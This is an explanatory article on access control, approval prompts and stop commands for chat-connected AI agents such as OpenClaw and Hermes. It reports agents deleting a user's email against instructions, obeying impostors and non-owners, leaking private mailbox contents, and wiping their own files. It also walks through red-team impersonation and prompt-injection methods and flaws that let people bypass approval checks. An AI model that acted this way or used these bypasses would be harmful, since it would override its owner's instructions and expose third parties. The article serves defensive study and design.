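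Omar's request about his brother would probably fail, because in current versions the model passes configuration changes to a tool named `openclaw`, which has its own owner check. The check protects the configuration only if Omar's runs can't change it some other way, so Nadia should not give operators an unsandboxed shell.

Sender limits also don't prevent prompt injection. `toolsBySender` chooses tools based on who sent the request that started the current turn and, as OpenClaw warns, does not authenticate anything else in the prompt. If Nadia asks the agent to deal with the morning's messages in the staff channel, the model reads Tom's text while it has access to the tools Nadia is allowed to use.

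A similar problem could arise if Tom's message joined a run that Omar had already started. OpenClaw defines the limits by who began the turn, so the outcome depends on whether the program starts a new turn for Tom. An operator who mixes roles in one group should test this with a harmless tool before relying on the limits.

Moltis, another agent gateway, denies every tool outside the operator's direct chat by default, according to its *Tool policy*. The operator can lift this denial with one setting, but tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, need a second setting. An allowlist or an exception for one sender can't bypass either default. Operators have to do more work before a guest can do anything useful, but if they forget a setting, the guest gets too little access instead of too much.

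Tenable, a security company, reports that Anthropic's Claude Tag, which brings Claude into Slack, uses the sender's own Claude account and connected services in a private chat. In a shared channel, it responds to any member within a set of permissions attached to the channel. The private arrangement largely avoids the confused deputy problem because the agent has only the sender's own access. The shared arrangement again requires controlling who is in the channel.

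### One owner or several roles

The simplest policy is to let only the owner command the agent, because the gateway then needs just one comparison for each way a request can arrive. But the bakery's table has fifteen combinations of role and command class, so if requests can arrive as slash commands, button presses, ordinary text and calls from connected devices, developers have up to sixty cases to get right.

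Most of the flaws described here could be exploited only by someone with some of the owner's rights but not all of them: a person who could talk to the agent but not command it, command it but not administer it, or approve devices without holding full rights. If there had been no such people, the Slack flaw and both pairing flaws would have given nobody additional power. The exception is the gap in Slack's interactive events, which let a workspace member bypass the sender check altogether, even if the list of allowed senders contained only the owner.

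The case against owner-only control is that other people still need the agent when the owner is away. If Priya can't ask the agent for anything herself, she may borrow Nadia's phone, or Nadia may share her login. The gateway then can't tell which of them gave an order.

Separate agents offer some of the benefits of roles with fewer decisions for each message. OpenClaw's documentation suggests a personal agent with full access, a family or work agent with a sandbox and read-only tools, and a public agent with no file or shell tools. The limits apply to the agent, so they stay the same whoever starts the run and whatever text the model reads. By default, though, the personal agent can read the other agents' sessions, so a guest's text could still reach it unless the owner restricts access between sessions.

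Owner-only control is better for one person with one assistant, because role tiers would add risk for no benefit. Tiers become worthwhile when several trusted people need different powers over the same work, as Omar and Priya do. Tom doesn't need a role on their agent. Nadia could instead give him a second agent that can read the orders and the delivery calendar but has no tool for changing either.

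## Approving and stopping an agent by chat message

An account with the right role can still send a harmful request, and the model can turn a harmless request into a harmful command. Requiring confirmation lets a person read the command before it runs. Hermes Agent, the open-source agent from Nous Research, requests confirmation by posting the command in the chat and waiting for a reply.

### How Hermes asks for permission

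According to Nous Research's *Security*, Hermes checks each shell command against a list of dangerous patterns before running it. The list includes deleting folders, dropping a database table, writing to system configuration, stopping a service, and running a script straight from the internet. Most of the patterns concern damage to the machine. A command that moves thousands of emails to the trash matches none of them, so Hermes could run it without asking.

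In the default mode, called "smart", a second model reviews each match. It approves low-risk commands, refuses clearly dangerous ones, and refers only uncertain cases to a person. In manual mode, a person decides every case. The sample configuration in an older copy of the documentation on Mintlify uses manual mode.

When an approval request reaches the chat, the run pauses. The person can approve it by replying with a word such as "yes", "ok" or "go", or by sending `/approve`. Nous Research added approval buttons for Slack and Telegram in *RELEASE v0.8.0*. If nobody answers within 300 seconds, Hermes refuses the command. A late answer has no effect, so the person has to ask again to get a new approval request. Nobody is available to approve commands during scheduled jobs and webhook runs, so by default Hermes refuses dangerous ones immediately.

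Hermes can also write and run scripts. It never checks the steps inside a script against the pattern list, so in a chat session it asks for approval once, before the script starts, and the approver has to judge the whole script.

The documentation and the project's tests conflict on whether plain words such as "yes" can approve a request. One of the *Tests for /approve and /deny gateway commands* is meant to show that only `/approve` works, not "yes". But the test never sends a "yes". It creates a request and checks that it is still waiting, so it would pass however Hermes treated the word.

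An operator should test with a harmless command whether "ok" counts as approval, because this affects who can approve. Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway* describes an optional split between administrators and regular users, which restricts slash commands but not ordinary chat. If "ok" does count, a regular user without access to `/approve` might still be able to approve a command by typing "ok". If the operator has named no administrators, every allowed user can run every slash command and can approve their own requests.

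CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-9350* (2026) describes a vulnerability in Hermes's approval check. Versions up to 2026.4.16 lacked authorization when running tasks in batches.

### Once, for a session or always

A plain approval covers one command. According to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, `/approve session` extends it to the rest of the session and `/approve always` makes it permanent. These longer approvals can cover a whole pattern of commands. For example, the sample approval list in Hermes's documentation contains the bare entry `rm`, the command for deleting files. If an owner chose "always" when approving the deletion of one old project folder, and the resulting entry were that broad, the agent could delete a different folder in a later session without asking.

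"Always" therefore belongs with the configuring commands in the bakery's permission table, although it looks like an answer to a question. It can also affect scheduled jobs, because Hermes lets them run commands that match a permanently approved rule. Removing an entry may not take effect immediately, because a running session can keep the old approval until someone restarts Hermes.

In Hermes, the `/yolo` command turns off approval prompts for the current session. The setting survives a gateway restart, but starting a new conversation turns the prompts back on. The command is a toggle, so someone who sends it without knowing the current state may do the opposite of what they intended. The documented reminders that the prompts are off are a banner and a status bar label, but a Telegram group has no status bar.

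Even in this mode, Hermes always refuses a fixed set of catastrophic commands, such as erasing the whole filesystem. The operator can also add patterns, and nobody can approve a matching command from chat. These rules match text and can miss commands run through scripts or aliases, so Nous Research warns operators not to rely on them for containment.

Hermes skips the dangerous-command check when commands run in a container, on the grounds that they cannot damage the host. But they can still damage systems outside the host. If the operator has passed a cloud password into the container, a command could delete the company's online backups without an approval prompt.

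### What an approval has to identify

An approver needs to see everything that determines what a command will do. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists the command with its arguments, the working folder, the agent, the full path of the program and the machine it will run on. The folder matters because "delete everything here" removes different files in each folder, and the path matters because two programs can have the same name.

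The approval text must also match the command that runs. In February 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed a flaw that could leave some of a command's arguments out of that text. OpenClaw now ties the text to the complete command and rejects certain mismatches.

The reply has to identify the request as well. Suppose the gateway gives each request a number *r* and records the exact action *a*, an expiry time *t*, and the set *P* of stable IDs that may approve it. The gateway should run an action only if:

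- it is identical to *a*;
- the reply names *r* and arrives before *t*;
- the account that replied is in *P*;
- nobody has already used, refused or cancelled the request.

OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design document, follows these rules closely. The first valid answer is final, even if another device answers later. An approval for one run works only once. If the gateway restarts, it cancels every waiting request, because it no longer holds the paused command. Knowing a request's ID or having a link to it doesn't give anyone the right to approve it.

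According to the same document, OpenClaw's existing code could, under some settings, allow an action after a request timed out. The maintainers planned to treat every timeout as a refusal. That is the right default because silence usually means nobody has read the request.

### Two requests and one "ok"

Suppose the bakery runs Hermes in a group chat, in manual mode. At 14:00 the agent asks for permission to delete last year's order files. At 14:02 a request to restart the web shop arrives from another part of the same job. Nadia, the owner, sees only the newer message and types "ok".

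In Hermes's tests, an approval without a number goes to the oldest waiting request. If a plain "ok" follows the same rule, its effect depends on when she sends it:

| Time of the "ok" | Oldest request first | Gateway that requires a number |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03 | Deletes the order files | Runs nothing and asks which request she means |
| 14:06 | Restarts the shop, because the deletion request has expired | Runs nothing and asks which request she means |
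| 14:08 | Approves nothing, because both requests have expired | Runs nothing |

At 14:03, Nadia would delete files, believing she had restarted a website. Hermes also accepts `/approve all`, which would release both commands and any request that arrived while she was typing.

Omar, who manages deliveries, could have typed the "ok" in reply to a colleague's question about lunch. A gateway that requires "approve 17" from Nadia's account ID would ignore his message because it has the wrong text and comes from the wrong account. Hermes's `/approve` command has no documented way to include a request number, so an operator should avoid leaving two requests open in one chat, or use buttons if each button turns out to be tied to a single request.

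### Buttons and reactions are commands too

A button can carry the request number, which removes the ambiguity, but the gateway still has to check who pressed it. GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (July 2, 2026) describes a flaw in how OpenClaw handled Telegram buttons.

When someone presses a button under a bot's message, Telegram sends the bot a callback event. OpenClaw could mark that person as an authorized sender before it applied `commands.allowFrom`, the operator's list of people who may use commands. Someone outside the list could therefore trigger command behaviour that the operator had reserved for others. Slack's slash commands had failed in a similar way in February, because the code initially assumed the sender was authorized.

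The maintainers fixed the Telegram flaw in version 2026.5.6. The advisory, which Corgea reproduces more fully, recommended that operators restrict these buttons to trusted chats until they could upgrade. It doesn't list the affected buttons, so it doesn't establish that a stranger could approve shell commands. GitLab scores the flaw at 8.6, based on the assumption that the attacker needs no privileges. NVD's *CVE-2026-53807 Detail* (2026), published three weeks before GitLab's date, shows a score of 7.7, based on the assumption that the attacker needs some.

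In an earlier Telegram flaw, OpenClaw checked button presses in private chats less strictly than it checked messages, so people who had not completed pairing could change a session's state, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35661* (2026).

OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* explains that the typed `/approve` command on Discord ignored the operator's list of approvers, so anyone who could send commands could release a shell command that was waiting for someone else's decision. GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) describes a similar gap in the gateway's own interface. A connected program without the approval permission could not approve a request directly, but it could send `/approve` as a chat message. The chat code then acted as a confused deputy, submitting the approval through an internal connection that had the permission.

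Emoji reactions need the same care. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), an approver on Matrix can react with a tick to allow a command once, a cross to refuse it, or an infinity sign to allow it permanently. People often add an emoji just to show they have seen a message, so an operator should reserve these symbols for approvals and tell the group what they do.

A developer should convert every button press, reaction, quoted reply and typed command into an account ID, a request number and a decision, and check all three in one function. OpenClaw's design takes this approach by sending every answer to a single service in the gateway. The platform adapters still have to supply the right account ID, so developers need to test each kind of input with an account that should be rejected.

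### When people stop reading the prompts

Frequent prompts can cause approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. If one request in 200 is harmful, someone who approves everything will be right 199 times and get little warning that they have stopped paying attention.

Smart mode reduces the number of prompts by letting a model decide the easier cases. Hermes also has a command, `hermes approvals suggest`, that searches the last 90 days for dangerous commands that ran and proposes permanent approval for those that recur. By default, two approvals are enough for a proposal. Hermes applies a proposal only if the operator agrees, and it never proposes permanent approval for destructive commands such as recursive deletion.

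This is useful for routine work, but the history doesn't record whether people read what they approved. In the documentation's example, `git push *` is first on the list, with 14 approvals. That pattern would also cover a forced push, which can overwrite colleagues' work. An operator who accepts the proposal should also add a rule that blocks forced pushes, which the documentation gives as an example elsewhere.

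Removing unnecessary approval prompts is better than asking people to concentrate harder. An agent that can write only to a test folder doesn't need permission for every file it changes there. The operator can then reserve prompts for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of something.

### Approval from a stolen account

Asking the owner to confirm an action in the same chat helps catch the model's own mistakes. It also helps against prompt injection, because someone who hides an instruction in an email usually can't answer a question on the owner's Telegram account.

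An approval prompt adds no protection if an attacker controls the chat account used to both instruct the agent and approve its actions. The attacker can ask the agent to delete the backups, then approve the deletion when the prompt arrives.

A second channel helps if it needs a separate login that the thief doesn't have. OpenClaw's design includes a review page where the operator signs in to the gateway before deciding. The link to that page can safely appear in the chat because it gives no access without the login. NVIDIA's *Which Agent Stack Lets Operators Approve or Deny OpenClaw Network Requests* (2026) describes a stricter separation in the company's NemoClaw software, where operators talk to the agent through Telegram but approve its blocked network requests in a terminal program.

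Hermes uses a second channel for pairing. The owner approves a new sender's code from the command line on the gateway's machine, so someone who has stolen only the owner's chat account can't approve an accomplice by replying to the bot.

The two channels have to be independent in practice. If the review page is already open in the browser of an unlocked phone, whoever holds the phone can use both. The agent also must not be able to change the approval settings. According to Nous Research, Hermes's file tools can write to the configuration file that contains those settings, and changes take effect immediately. An operator who relies on confirmation should run the agent's tools in an isolated environment that can't reach that file.

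A second channel is inconvenient when the owner is away from a computer, and requiring it for every prompt would probably lead people to use `/yolo`. It makes the most sense for the few actions that could do more harm than an hour's delay would.

### The agent that did not stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until she agreed. The agent began deleting her email anyway. She could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident.

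The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the program shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more text, and compaction removed her instruction. The requirement to confirm deletions existed only as text for the model. A check in code before each deletion would not have depended on that text.

Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that Yue lost more than 200 emails to the agent. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

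Her screenshot shows four messages in four minutes. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* helps explain why they had no effect. Before that change, the program recognized `/stop` and, when sent as the whole message, the words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". An earlier test had required OpenClaw not to treat "stop please" as a request to stop.

| Yue's message | Recognized before the change | Recognized from version 2026.2.24-beta.1 |
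|---|---|---|
| A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The release notes don't mention Yue, but the new phrases match her wording almost exactly. The maintainers also added stop words in other languages and allowed punctuation at the end, so "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" works.

If Yue was running a version from just before the change, a plain "stop" might have ended the run. She could hardly have been expected to know that adding the agent's name would make the agent treat an emergency stop as ordinary conversation. The longer list still depends on exact phrases. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* does not list "Please stop deleting my email", and "wait" is no longer on the English list.

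The maintainers presumably kept exact matching so that a request such as "stop the newsletter" would still reach the agent. But a missed stop can mean losing an inbox, which is much worse than the repeated work that an unnecessary stop usually causes. During a run, the gateway could pause on any short message that begins with "stop" and ask what the sender meant.

### What a stop command has to do

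A stop command should not wait for the model. By default, OpenClaw passes ordinary messages to an active run when the run next calls the model, and Hermes lets a running tool finish before it applies a correction. Either way, the message could take effect too late to stop, for example, a shell command that deletes email in a loop. Hermes Agent's *Gateway internals* describes a separate route for `/stop`, `/approve` and `/deny`, which the gateway handles immediately even while the agent is busy.

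The command also has to reach everything the run started. In Hermes, `/stop` interrupts the agent and kills its background processes. OpenClaw's version clears queued messages and stops any other agents the run launched. For background processes started by the shell tool, however, OpenClaw instructs users to ask the agent to kill them, which again depends on the model following the request.

Hermes has another command, `/pause`, which its documentation calls a global emergency stop. It prevents new work from starting but lets current work finish, so it would not have saved Yue's email. Slack doesn't allow slash commands inside message threads and never delivers them to Hermes, so a person in a thread has to type `!stop` instead. An operator should try the stop command in every kind of conversation where the agent works, preferably while it is running a long, harmless task.

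The owner also needs a way to stop the agent if the gateway has frozen or the chat platform is down. They can access the machine remotely, or revoke the agent's access at the email provider, which they can often do from a phone.

### Who should be able to stop it

There is a good case for letting more people stop an agent than start it. The owner may be asleep or on a plane when someone else notices the damage. Stopping the agent gives nobody access to files or accounts, and the owner can usually restart the work. For similar reasons, factories put emergency stop buttons where any worker can reach them.

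In Hermes, by contrast, someone may be able to start a run but not stop it. If an operator turns on separate permissions for administrators and regular users, regular users can still start work by chatting, but they can't use `/stop` unless the operator adds it to their permitted commands.

The argument against letting more people stop an agent is that interruptions can also do damage. A run that ends halfway through moving files may leave some in the old location and some in the new one. If any account can stop an agent that watches for break-ins, an intruder could stop it too. In a public Discord server, one visitor could keep stopping the agent all day. Hermes's `/stop` also kills running background processes, so one person could end a job that a colleague still needs.

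For most teams, everyone who can start a run in a conversation should be able to stop any run there, without confirmation. A guest who sees the agent deleting the wrong files shouldn't have to find the owner first, as he would under the bakery's table, which let a guest stop only his own runs. The gateway should still check the account ID, and it should post the name of whoever stopped the run so that colleagues can ask why. Restarting the run should require the same authority as starting it.

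Stopping the whole gateway affects people in other conversations, so only the owner and a few operators should be able to do it. An agent that does security monitoring or moves money also needs tighter limits on who can stop individual runs. Its developers can let the current step finish or be undone before the run ends.

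## An experiment in which agents judged for themselves who their owner was

An operator can skip most access controls, tell the agent who its owner is, and leave the rest to the model's judgment. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which researchers tried to break six agents set up roughly this way.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn worked on one Discord server and used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira worked on another server and used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents also had email accounts and handled much of their incoming mail themselves. They had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions.

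Twenty AI researchers took part in February 2026, and the organizers encouraged them to attack the agents in any way they could think of. The resulting paper contains eleven case studies and five more in which the agents did not fail as the researchers had expected.

The organizers wanted to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur. A single success is enough to show that an attack is possible. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the paper.

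### The impostor who opened a new channel

On February 10, a researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID had not changed and refused again.

The researcher kept the false name and opened a new private channel with Ash. This channel had no earlier messages, so the model saw neither the refused requests nor its own warnings about the account. It accepted the researcher as Chris based only on the display name and the tone of the conversation.

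Ash then complied with a request to shut down. It also wiped the files that held its memory, its tool settings, its character and its records of the people it had dealt with. The paper describes these files as deleted in one passage and modified in another. Finally, the impostor changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access by adding instructions to the text the model reads. The impostor didn't need Chris's password, because the agent's record of who was in charge existed only as text that the agent could edit.

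Nine days later, Natalie Shapira used the same method on Ash. Posing as Chris, she described an invented emergency involving a dangerous person and asked Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list and other people too. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, recipients were asking Shapira about the message.

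The earlier attack mainly harmed Chris, but this one spread a false accusation to people who had never used the agent. This attack also shows that restoring Ash after February 10 had not given it a reliable way to recognize its owner.

### What people got without impersonating anyone

Most of the researchers who obtained files and emails did not claim to be the owner. Shapira asked the agents Doug and Mira to run commands, list folders, create and transfer files, and disclose emails that might have been private. They did most of this without involving their owner, Andy, even when a task had no apparent purpose. They refused a more suspicious-looking request for their configuration files. Doug also refused to arrange a meeting with Andy for another researcher, but revealed Andy's private email address when refusing.

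Ash disclosed more to a researcher whose email to it had gone missing. He presented the problem as urgent and asked for a list of recent messages so that he could look for the email. Ash gave him a file of 124 email records that included senders' addresses and subject lines, though most of the emails were unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent him the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

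Jarvis worked for a fictional owner whose mailbox the researchers had filled with invented personal details. When a researcher asked for the Social Security number that appeared in one of the emails, Jarvis refused. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number, a bank account number and medical details unredacted. The model apparently treated the first request as suspicious but did not check whether the researcher was allowed to read the mailbox. A gateway that reserved the email tool for the owner would have refused both requests without having to detect sensitive information.

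In another case, Ash did ask for confirmation, but from the wrong person. Shapira had told Ash a secret by email and wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked her twice to confirm, and she agreed both times. Ash never asked Chris, who then had to reinstall the software by hand. Shapira's email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

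*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses this case to argue that a confirmation adds no security if the person making the request can also give it. The model had followed a sensible procedure, but it had not been told that only the owner's answer counted.

### Attacks the agents resisted

The agents did not obey every request. One researcher tried more than 14 variations of a message formatted to look specially authorized. The agent rejected all of them, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority." Ash refused to help forge the sender of an email, no matter how Shapira explained the request. Jarvis had disclosed its owner's emails but refused to alter the stored copies.

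When Shapira asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although they used the same model. Doug later warned Mira that the request fitted a pattern of probing, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no entry about this in Mira's memory files, so it is unclear whether the promise would have outlasted the conversation.

In one of these cases, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be Andy. He said someone had stolen Andy's Discord and email accounts, and he told the agents to stop listening to the impostor. Both agents refused. To check, they messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether Andy was still using it, and accepted the answer.

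They reached the right conclusion, but the check proved nothing, since a thief who controlled the account would have given the same answer. Checking account IDs in code would not have helped either, because a stolen account keeps its ID. Doug also rejected other forms of proof because the sender controlled them. That is reasonable, but an owner who really had lost the account could not have persuaded the agent by email. An owner needs another way back in, such as direct access to the machine that runs the agent.

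### Why the model's judgment failed

In the original channel, Ash could compare the impostor's user ID with the ID on earlier messages. In the new channel, Discord presumably still supplied the ID, but Ash had nothing to compare it with, so it relied on the name and tone, which the sender had chosen.

Suspicion did not carry over to the new channel because the warnings were in the old channel's history. Separate histories protect privacy, but here they also let the impostor try again without that suspicion. An operator can keep histories separate and still block an attacker everywhere by having the gateway store the blocked account's ID outside any conversation.

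The failures with non-owners had another cause. Shapira did not hide her identity from Mira, but Mira still ran her commands. The agent could tell who was asking but had no firm rule about what that person was allowed to request. Shapira and colleagues call this the lack of a "stakeholder model", a clear representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions may affect, and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, most recent or most forceful.

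Ash's behaviour in a quarrel with one researcher fits this description. The researcher was angry that Ash had published his name, and demanded that it leave the Discord server. Ash spent more than an hour promising to go. When Chris told it that it could stay, it immediately agreed to stay. Ash gave Chris's word more weight than the researcher's, but had not consulted Chris before giving in to the researcher.

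*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) suggests that a model that tries to compensate by questioning the person can make matters worse. Models that correctly said they could not verify a user's claim to be their developer could still treat the claim as established after interviewing the user. Qwen and Mistral models asked detailed questions about their own architecture and training, but a convincing answer is not authenticated evidence. The paper distinguishes this mistake from granting access, since a model can be wrong about who someone is and still refuse their request. The mistake becomes dangerous when an application accepts the model's conclusion in place of a login.

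### Whether newer models do better

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models in July on eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*. It ran each scenario five times per model and counted the scenario as a failure if the model attempted the dangerous action even once. Claude Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in six, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in four each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash in three each.

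Eight scenarios are too few to establish that a model is safe. A model with an independent 10% chance of failing each scenario would still pass all eight about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Two of the scenarios also involved poisoned documents, so the totals do not measure only whether a model recognizes its owner.

Kodathala also reconstructed the eleven original case studies and ran them on six models. One model attempted the dangerous action in the owner-impersonation case, two did in the case about obeying non-owners, and none did in the case based on the disclosed mailbox. Each reconstructed case tests resistance to only one version of the attack, so the apparent improvement may not hold against human attackers, who can change their approach after each refusal. The original impostor succeeded only after several people had failed.

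Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on how well they serve several people at once. In one test, the model guards confidential information that only certain users may see. Unauthorized users try to get it by claiming permission they do not have, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score measures how well the model avoids disclosing information to them, and the utility score measures how well it serves people who are entitled to the information:

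| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol disclosed almost nothing to people who shouldn't have received it, but it also failed many people it should have helped. Such an agent might suit a payroll department, although its users would probably be dissatisfied. GLM-5.3 came closest to both protecting information and helping the people entitled to it.

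Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, so a single-question test would have made it look much safer than it was. Testing longer conversations matters for chat agents because a group member can keep asking for days.

These tests are easier than the owner-impersonation case in one respect, because the prompt always correctly identifies the speaker. Irrelevant cues can still influence a model. In a separate test of conflicting instructions, Yang and colleagues usually gave the highest authority to someone with a junior job title, and told the model to go by the stated authority level instead of the title. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests it still relied partly on the titles. The three other models they tested this way showed no clear change.

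### Putting the owner's ID in the instructions

As a partial remedy for Discord, Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's system instructions along with the display name. The model could then recognize the owner in any channel. They point out that not every platform provides a stable ID.

The proposal would probably have stopped the impostor, because it supplies the fact that the model lacked, and it takes only a minute to add. Ash had already used the ID correctly in the first channel, and Doug and Mira also based their trust on Andy's Discord ID.

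Other experiments also suggest that models judge better when they have the relevant facts. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examined agents whose memory contained login details belonging to other users. When each entry named its owner, the agents misused someone else's account in about 0.4% of runs, averaged over seven models. Even with these labels, agents used another person's login in 9 of 95 runs when their notes had no line about the person making the request, compared with 1 of 390 when that line was present. An operator who writes the owner's ID into the instructions should therefore also give the model the current sender's ID.

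Kodathala and colleagues found a similar effect when 15 models automatically approved or refused an agent's actions. When the agent under attack described its own action, the models caught 30% of the attacks. When trusted code wrote the description from the actual request, they caught 98%, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Those refusals were mostly due to a flaw in the test material.

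However, adding more text about authority does not always help. Yang and colleagues added an authenticated list of users and roles to the prompt, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy in following conflicting instructions rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B but fell by 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for two other models were too small to distinguish from chance.

The proposal also would not fix most of the problems in the experiment. It would not have stopped Mira from running Shapira's commands, since Mira did not mistake Shapira for someone else. Ash could edit its own instructions, so anyone who persuaded it once could have had it replace Chris's ID with another. At a minimum, the ID would have to be stored where the agent cannot change it.

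The software that fills in the prompt can also misidentify the owner. OpenClaw already put information about senders into its instructions. OpenClaw's *fix: restore discord owner hint from allowlists* describes one way it did this, which was to present a sender to the model as the owner if that sender was on the list of people allowed to use the agent in a Discord server or channel. If an operator had listed five colleagues, OpenClaw would have presented each of them as the owner.

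OpenClaw fixed a related confusion in *Agents: clarify authorized sender prompt*. The prompt had listed certain phone numbers and told the model to treat messages from them as coming from the user. The new version describes the people using those numbers as authorized senders and adds, "do not assume they are the owner." That is more accurate, but the model still has to decide what an authorized sender who is not the owner may do.

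### Checking the ID in code

A gateway could have allowed only Chris's account ID to use the tools that shut down the agent or change its files. It would have blocked the impostor in the new channel as well as the old one, because comparing IDs does not require the conversation's history.

Shapira and colleagues are more pessimistic about authentication. They argue that instructions can't be authenticated reliably because a model receives them in the same stream of text as data. This is a good argument against asking the model to authenticate them, but the gateway can check who sent a message because it receives the sender's ID separately. The argument still applies to prompt injection.

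Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* is a gateway of this kind that runs on a separate machine the agent cannot control. Each user's software signs every message with a secret key, and the gateway links the agent's later tool calls to that user. When Kodathala treated the sender as a non-owner, the gateway blocked every dangerous action the 15 models attempted. Kodathala acknowledges that the rules guaranteed this result by denying those tools to non-owners, but the result is still useful because it did not depend on the model.

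A more informative comparison applied two policies to nine cases from the experiment. The policy that examined only the requested action blocked four attacks, while the one that also checked who was asking blocked all nine. In the five attacks that only the second policy blocked, the attackers used tools that the owner legitimately needed, such as the shell. A gateway that doesn't check who is asking has to give such a tool to everyone or to nobody. Kodathala wrote both policies for this comparison, so it shows what the identity check adds and does not rank competing products.

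The system is impractical for most operators because ordinary Discord and Telegram apps do not sign messages for someone else's gateway. These operators will have to rely on the account ID that the platform reports.

Owner checks written in code can fail too. In Kodathala's tests with two existing agent programs, when the model had both the protected tools and the program's built-in ones, it performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. An operator who adds an owner check to one shell tool should therefore remove any other tool that can run commands. The check also has to compare the right field, which OpenClaw's Discord allowlist did not always do before version 2026.5.7, according to OSV.

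The owner's ID is still worth including in the instructions, because it may help the model detect an odd request that no rule covers. *Harness-MU* (2026) also combines checks outside the model with the model's own judgment, for agents with several users. The model that writes a reply receives one person's request and guidance from a separate component on what action to take, such as refusing but offering other help.

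### The advice the researchers did not follow

OpenClaw's maintainers advise running separate gateways for people who do not trust each other. They could reasonably object that the experiment's organizers ignored this advice by letting many people interact with one agent and asking them to attack it.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge in the web version of their paper that their setup did not implement OpenClaw's security recommendations and is best considered a homemade system for several users and agents. The setup section of the February preprint omits this, so people who read only the preprint could easily have taken the results as a test of OpenClaw as its developers intended it to run.

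The web version also describes unrestricted shell access as a departure from the default settings. That is only partly convincing. Giving some agents administrator rights did go beyond the defaults, but the defaults already let an agent run shell commands without approval, which OpenClaw calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

The objection is a strong defence of OpenClaw. If the operator had allowed only Chris's account ID, the impostor's messages would never have reached the model. The experiment therefore does not show that a properly restricted OpenClaw agent would accept a stranger as its owner.

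It is much weaker as a defence of letting the model judge who is who. Operators are advised not to share an agent with untrusted people because the agent can't reliably keep them apart, and the experiment shows in detail what can happen when someone relies on it anyway. Many operators will be tempted to do so because adding an agent to an existing Discord server is easier than running a separate gateway for each person.

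Closing Discord to strangers would also have left the agents' mailboxes open. The false claim that Andy had lost his accounts arrived by email, and Doug and Mira had to decide whether to believe it. An operator who wants an agent to read mail from the public can't keep such messages from reaching the model, but can stop their senders from starting a run with access to the shell or the agent's own instructions.

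## GitHub comments and who may start a coding agent

GitHub already records who may change each repository (the store of a project's files and their history). An operator can have a coding agent accept commands from the same people instead of writing an allowlist from scratch.

A public repository needs a rule about who may start a coding agent, because an issue, a comment or a pull request can each start one. Anyone with a free account can open an issue (a bug report or a request), comment on one, or propose a change to the code in a pull request.

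### From a comment to a run

The Claude Code GitHub Action runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, inside a repository. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, a developer comments "@claude fix the TypeError in the user dashboard component". Claude then works on the code and reports its progress in a comment on the same issue or pull request.

The comment reaches Claude through a workflow, a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that start them. According to Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026), GitHub runs these jobs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. GitHub gives the runner a token, a credential that lets programs in the job act on the repository. The workflow file sets the token's permissions, and the token expires when the job ends. The runner may also receive secrets, such as the model's API key or a password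 for publishing software.

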